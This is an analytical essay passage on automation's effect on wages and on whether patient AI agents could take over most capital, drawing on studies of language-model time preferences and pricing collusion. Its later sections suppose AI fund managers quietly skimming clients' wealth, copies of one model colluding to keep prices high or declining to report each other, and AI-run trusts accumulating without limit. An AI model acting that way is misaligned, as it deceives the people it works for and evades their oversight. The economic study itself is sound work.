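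So far AI has had little visible effect on these numbers. Trammell and Korinek report that the capital share rose only modestly in data up to 2025, and that other causes can easily explain the rise. In the June 2026 conversation, Imas said that any effect on American employment is hard to see, apart from a possible slowdown in the hiring of junior software developers.

We can't infer much about full automation from this, because the elasticity measures how well today's machines replace workers. It could stay below 1 until machines can do almost everything. Trammell and Korinek explain why with a model in which output requires many tasks and machines can do only some of them. The table gives an example with 20 machines per worker, each as productive as a person, and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks.

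| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 95% |
| 80% | 7.7 | 56% |
| 90% | 3.9 | 20% |
| 95% | 1.1 | 5% |
| 100% | 1 | 5% |

At first, automation raises wages because workers can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, which limit production. Later, too many workers crowd into too few tasks, and wages fall. Once machines can do everything, a worker earns only what a machine earns. An economist who studied this economy when machines could do 80% of tasks would find that labor and capital were gross complements and that wages had been rising, even though wages were about to collapse.

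If the number of machines also grew, wages would peak later and higher. In 2024, Korinek and Donghyun Suh fitted a similar model to economic data and also found that wages rise and then fall to a low level. But Trammell and Korinek warn that the final level depends on quantities that nobody can observe directly, so the data are equally consistent with a high wage after full automation.

A better warning sign might be capital's share of the income from a product's whole supply chain. A factory without workers still uses machines that people built from materials that people mined. In Patel's conversation, Trammell said that, counting these earlier steps, capital receives only about half of the income from making computers and electronics in the United States, and that this share has been very stable. If it began to climb toward 100% for some important goods, machines would be getting close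 to reproducing themselves without human labor, even if wages elsewhere were still rising.

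## Apply the checks to AI agents that own wealth

If nearly all income came from machines, AI agents might come to own some of the capital that produces it. An AI agent doesn't age, can copy itself and may follow a saving rule more consistently than a family does, so some of the conditions that keep patient people from taking over all wealth could constrain AI agents less.

A check binds if the condition it tests for would stop patient AI agents from taking over capital. It binds weakly if the condition would only slow or limit them, and fails if it would make little difference. Economists built nearly all the models behind the checks for people and foundations, so the verdicts about AI agents are inferences, except where a source argues the point directly.

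### What the agent is and what it can own

"AI agent" can mean a trained model, one running copy of it, or a firm or trust that an AI manages. The difference matters because a copy may run for only a few minutes and a model may stay in service for a year or two, while a trust can last for centuries and replace its model many times.

In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, the legal scholar Peter Salib says that under current law, AI systems are the property of the people or companies that own or make them. Whatever an AI system earns therefore belongs to its owner. Salib thinks current law makes a catastrophe more likely. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues for changing the law to let AIs own property.

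An AI can control wealth that it doesn't own. A company or trust can hold the assets and let an AI decide what to buy and how much to spend. Software that holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can even spend the money without anyone's approval. The realistic case in late 2026 is therefore an AI that manages wealth for someone else. The relevant discount rate is that of whoever sets the spending rule, such as a patient founder who orders the AI to reinvest everything.

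It is also unclear what an AI agent would consume. In his June 2026 conversation with Phil Trammell and Alex Imas, Patel mentioned von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves in every solar system they reach. An AI agent like this could own almost all capital while people still did nearly all the consuming.

### How patient language models are

AI researchers often use the term "discount factor" differently from economists. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, developers usually use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this keeps endless sums of rewards finite and helps the calculations converge, so developers often treat the discount factor as a setting to tune. We can't tell from this setting how the finished system would handle money.

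Several studies have instead asked language models to choose between money now and more money later. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) told 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options in half the cases, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The table shows some of the results.

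| Model | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% |

Most of the models chose consistently, and telling them the user's name made little difference. But their discount rates may not measure patience. A model acting for a user may discount at 5% only because it estimates that the user could earn 5% elsewhere.

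Fish and colleagues also told models which interest rate to use, and every model they tested this way chose accordingly at least 94% of the time. This suggests that an owner can make a model act patiently just by telling it to, which may matter more for a takeover than the rates in the table.

In another test, language models were far less patient than Fish and colleagues' rates suggest. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a standard questionnaire, the models discount the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. By this measure, a sum of money loses half its value to people when delayed by about 77 days, and to the models when delayed by 230 to 615 days.

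*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that most models' choices don't fit any consistent way of discounting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues find a similar problem in the small model they study most closely. They offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years that only the first option could meet. The model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of 29 other models, only the most advanced nearly always chose correctly.

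In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) study something closer to real saving decisions. They asked 1,000 Americans to write requests for financial advice, gave the requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated people following its advice all their lives. They then estimated what preferences would lead someone to save this way. The best fit for GPT-5.2 was a yearly discount factor of 1.034, or a discount rate of about −3.3%, which means the advice gives next year's wellbeing more weight than this year's. The discount factor for Gemini 3 Flash was 1.054.

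It seems unlikely that these models really prefer the future to the present, because much of their advice follows simple rules. For example, more than 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended for retirement were 4% of savings or less, which matches a popular rule of thumb. With a more structured request, the discount factor fell to 0.990, a discount rate of about 1%.

Who would take over depends on θ, the speed at which marginal utility falls as consumption rises, as well as on the discount rate. Choukhmane and colleagues estimate that θ is 5.3 for the same advice. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, an agent with these preferences would need an interest rate of about 7.3% for its consumption to grow that fast. A household with a discount rate of 3% and a θ of 1 would need only 5%, so it would take over despite being much less patient.

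We also don't know whether a model's answers predict how it would manage its own wealth. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) notes that people who give less patient answers save less, although being short of money also makes people's answers less patient. Fish and colleagues checked whether another of their tests, about efficiency and equality, predicts political bias, but they didn't run a similar check for patience. Choukhmane and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that put language models into saving problems. One, by Verstyuk and Douglas, uses Krusell and Smith's economy, which would be a good place to test whether models that give patient answers also end up rich.

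### Credit and insurance

Limits on borrowing against wages protect people equally well from AI and human lenders. However, they protect only people's consumption and don't stop AI agents from taking over the capital.

This check probably fails for less patient AI agents. An AI's owner can sell it, which is the same as selling all its future earnings. Those earnings might not last long anyway. Suppose an AI agent earns 100 a year after paying for its computing, but newer systems reduce its earnings by 30% a year. At an interest rate of 5%, its future earnings are worth about 286, compared with 2,000 if they never fell. The agent couldn't borrow much against them, but even without any debt, it would earn only about 5 a year after ten years.

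Income risk gives less patient agents a reason to keep some capital. AI agents might need less capital for this, because copies with the same goals have no reason to cheat each other and could easily pool their income. Suppose each copy faces a 20% risk of its own and a 5% risk common to all copies, such as a competitor releasing a better model. By the rule of thumb for precautionary saving, a copy on its own would keep saving as long as its discount rate was no more than 4.25 percentage points above the interest rate. If thousands of copies pooled their income, only the common risk would remain, and that limit would fall to 0.25 points.

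People can't pool their risks so easily, and automation might make their wages less certain. But a very patient AI-run trust could still own most of the capital. In the two-household economy, if the trust has a discount rate of 1% and workers with a discount rate of 4% hold half a year of wages in reserve, the trust owns about 94% of the capital. Income risk therefore does little to limit the trust's share, unless many people are almost as patient as the trust.

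### Whether AI agents ever have enough

Ramsey's thrifty families stop saving once they reach bliss. An AI agent with a limited goal, such as paying for its own servers for a century, would also eventually stop saving, but one that wants as many factories or solar systems as possible would keep going.

In the June 2026 conversation, Patel argued that selection favors the second kind. Evolution produced animals whose drives help them survive, and competition should similarly favor firms and AI agents that want to grow. Even if there were only a few such agents, their preferences would eventually determine what the economy produced, because their wealth would grow faster than everyone else's. Suppose agents that spend nothing start with 0.1% of all wealth, and everyone else spends 4% of their wealth each year. If all of them earn the same return, the agents own half of all wealth after about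 173 years.

Imas replied that people usually get tired of accumulating wealth and want to enjoy it or win admiration by spending it. Imas also replied that if people have enough of what capital produces, returns fall, so rich people have less reason to invest and consume more instead.

The second reply is a weak argument about ownership. Lower returns slow the growth of everyone's wealth, but they don't remove the difference between those who spend 4% and those who spend nothing. In Becker's steady state, returns have fallen as far as they can, and the most patient household owns all the capital. Falling returns better support the claim Imas was mainly defending, that wages will survive.

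The first reply works for most people, but Imas accepted that Patel would be right about anyone who valued accumulation for its own sake. He also saw no reason for a fully autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans. Trammell added that even people who don't love wealth may want more of it without limit, to compete for political or religious influence or to create as many happy beings as possible.

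Patel's argument has a different weakness, which is that firms are not the same as their owners. A firm can grow for decades while its shareholders sell their shares to pay for holidays. Competition favors firms that grow, but whoever buys the shares ends up owning the capital. For selection to favor patient AI agents as owners, they must be able to keep what they earn, and the law doesn't currently let them do that in their own name.

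Satiation prevents a takeover only if every agent that can own capital eventually has enough wealth that it wants no more. Developers could design AI agents this way, but a single agent that always wants more, and whose ownership is secure, might still take over all wealth. If only wasteful heirs and spending by foundations have stopped such agents so far, as Trammell thinks, the outcome depends mainly on what happens when a successor takes charge of an AI agent's wealth.

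### Replacement as a kind of death

Companies regularly retire AI models or retrain them in ways that can change their goals. If a model cares only about what happens while it is running, this affects its saving just as a high chance of death would. With a 50% chance of retirement each year, a model with a discount rate of 1% would act as if the rate were 51% and save almost nothing.

If a trust owns the wealth, its saving may change when a new model takes over. Successive models from the same developer can differ a lot. In Fish and colleagues' test, the implied rate rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A trust that upgraded without telling the new model how to save might therefore start spending faster.

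The formula for heirs who differ in patience shows how reliable succession has to be. Suppose patient funds grow 4 percentage points a year faster than others, and whenever a fund loses its saving rule, the new rule has a one in ten chance of being patient.

| Yearly chance of losing the saving rule | Patient funds' share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 4% | 32% |
| 10% | 15% |

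The second row describes a trust that changes models once a year and keeps its rule in 99% of changes. If it changed models every month with the same reliability, it would lose its rule in about 11% of years, and patient funds would own less than in the last row. Frequent upgrades can therefore prevent a takeover even if each one is quite reliable.

A written rule can solve this problem. Trammell and Patel argue that AI agents may be able to commit to a policy much more easily than people can, and that people who want to control their heirs' spending will invest in ways to do so. The results on instructions support this, since a trust could instruct every new model to use the same discount rate.

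But anyone who can alter the model or its instructions, such as a developer, a thief or a court, can also break its saving rule. Rios-Sialer and colleagues made a small model's choices more or less patient by changing its internal activity while it ran. They raised the odds that it favored the long term by a factor of about 3.4, though stronger changes made its writing worse.

This check constrains a model that owns wealth itself, but not a trust that can enforce its rule each time its model is replaced. The law could still stop such a trust. Trammell and Patel point out that the requirement for American foundations to spend 5% each year would hardly matter if interest rates were many times higher. With a return of 20% and costs of 1%, a foundation that paid out 5% would still grow by 14% a year. Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals. Such a minimum could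 work for AI-run trusts if it rose with the interest rate.

### Copies as heirs

Dividing a fortune among copies doesn't weaken a patient group if all the copies have the same goals, because each would use its share as the original would have. Copies also don't marry impatient partners or favor one heir over another. The check on how estates are divided therefore fails for AI agents that copy themselves accurately. If the copies learn from different work and gradually come to want different things, the risk is the same as when a trust replaces its model.

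Newcomers can dilute a patient group's share of wealth even if nobody in the group dies, and the number of AI agents could grow very quickly. But under current law, new agents belong to whoever makes them, so they add to their makers' wealth instead of competing with it.

Property rights for AIs wouldn't necessarily change this. If anyone can copy an AI cheaply, competition pushes a copy's earnings down toward the cost of running it, which leaves it nothing to save. New agents would become significant owners only if they had skills that others couldn't copy or if someone gave them capital, so this check probably fails too.

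### Large owners and collusion

A few AI-run funds could become large enough to limit their saving in order to protect their returns, and they might coordinate better than human owners do. None of the AI collusion studies discussed here tested saving, but several tested whether language models that set prices learn to keep them high.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. The models' written reasoning suggests that they avoided price cuts partly because they expected competitors to retaliate. Small changes to their instructions changed prices a lot.

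*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) specified how patient each agent should be. Patient agents charged more than the competitive price, while impatient ones competed. The result also depended on the number of sellers.

| Patient sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Collusion broke down completely when the researchers mixed language models with agents that used Q-learning, a simpler trial-and-error method, because the two kinds of agents couldn't interpret each other's signals. But developers may accidentally make collusion more stable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that when researchers automatically improve agents' instructions to raise profits, the agents learn to keep prices high more steadily, and the same instructions work in new markets.

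High prices would help patient AI owners by increasing the return on their companies. Agreeing to save less would be harder and might help everyone else. Suppose again that the interest rate is 10% minus 1 percentage point per unit of capital, and that ten equal AI-run funds have a discount rate of 2%. If each fund considers only its own effect on the rate, they save until it falls to about 2.7%. If they acted as one and nobody else could save, they would stop at 6%. But people with a discount rate of 3% would buy capital whenever the interest rate was above 3%, so the funds couldn't keep it there for long. By saving less, the funds would let these less patient people own some of the capital.

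A price cut is also easier to notice than extra saving, which may take years to affect the interest rate and could happen in another country. The pricing experiments are therefore weak evidence that funds could agree to limit their saving. The check on large owners is weak even while returns to capital diminish. After full automation, returns might no longer fall as owners save more, in which case the check would fail.

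### Luck and shared forecasts

The informal post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* argues that luck could determine who ends up with all the wealth. If all investors use the same powerful AI to maximize their returns, their agents reach similar conclusions, and a few get ahead early by chance. Companies today become inefficient as they grow, but an AI can copy itself to manage each new business. The fastest-growing agent therefore buys up or outcompetes the rest until one conglomerate owns everything of value.

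The post doesn't include a model, and it isn't clear that copying removes every cost of size. But even if the post is right about firms, a single conglomerate could have millions of shareholders. Luck would determine how rich each was at the start. After that, they would all earn the same return, so their shares could change only if some spent more than others, and the more patient shareholders would stay rich.

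Patient AI agents can also reduce the effect of luck by spreading their wealth across many investments. Patel thinks this has become harder because privately held companies earn much of the gain from AI. Trammell replied that, excluding very small firms, privately held companies account for well under 20% of the value of American companies, and that the leading AI developers will probably sell shares to the public before long. Luck is therefore a weak barrier to patient agents taking over all wealth, though it could matter more during a short period in which a few privately held companies capture most of the gains.

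Copies of one model probably also make the same mistakes. Suppose a thousand funds bet on a fair coin at fair odds, and each puts 55% of its money on one side and 45% on the other. If half of them favor heads and half favor tails, one half gains what the other loses, so the group loses nothing on that toss. If all of them favor heads because they use the same model, the group typically loses about 0.5% per bet. At one bet a month, that is about 6% a year, more than most advantages in patience could offset.

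Different developers' models might share mistakes too. Choukhmane and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave much the same financial advice as GPT-5.2. But even identical models don't always invest identically, since repeating a request to the same model typically changed the recommended share of stocks by several percentage points.

Shared mistakes matter only if someone else forecasts better and can bet against them. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget will eventually be able to buy equally good AI advice. If so, forecasting skill will no longer separate rich investors from poor ones, and they will differ only in patience, starting wealth and willingness to take the right risks. A patient fund can also avoid most of these losses by holding the whole market. This check is weak now and would fail in the world Trammell and Patel describe.

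### Wages and the question of who holds the capital

Wages still give people a minimum level of consumption that doesn't depend on owning capital, but this check fails if full automation makes wages very low. In Assadi's scenario, AIs do essentially all the work and people live on income from the land and companies they own, so people would have to remain owners to keep their incomes.

People might not keep most of the wealth if AIs can own property and are more patient than people. Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth and spend 4% of their wealth each year, while AI agents own the rest and spend 1% of theirs. If both earn the same return, people's share falls to 50% after about 73 years, without anyone breaking the law. People would still get richer if returns were high enough, as less patient families do in other economies with constant returns.

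A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay raises a stronger objection, based on an essay by the blogger Beren. The reader argues that AIs will probably end up with nearly all the capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital that existing owners don't hold, and AIs will know better than people which investments are good. The descendants of today's rich would then lose their wealth along with everyone else. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* quotes Beren's comparison of people in such a world to the landowning aristocracies that lived on rents before the Industrial Revolution, and uses it to describe a peaceful transition in which humans and AIs share power.

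An AI agent with better information than people can gain wealth at their expense even if they keep their legal rights. Suppose an AI manager keeps 2% of its clients' wealth each year, through fees or trades that favor itself, and invests it at the same return the clients earn. The clients' share of the combined wealth then halves about every 35 years, as if they were 2 percentage points less patient than the manager. They might not notice, because their accounts could still be growing.

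Competition between AI managers could keep such fees low, and clients could use one AI to check another. But copies of the same model, or models that had learned to cooperate, might not report each other. The evidence on collusion is therefore more relevant to whether people keep their capital than to whether large owners limit their saving.

The checks also depend on owners being able to keep what they own. A commenter on the post about a single conglomerate argues that people with few shares would eventually lose even those, because the largest owners could change the laws or use force. Patience wouldn't protect anyone from that, whether the largest owners were AIs or people.
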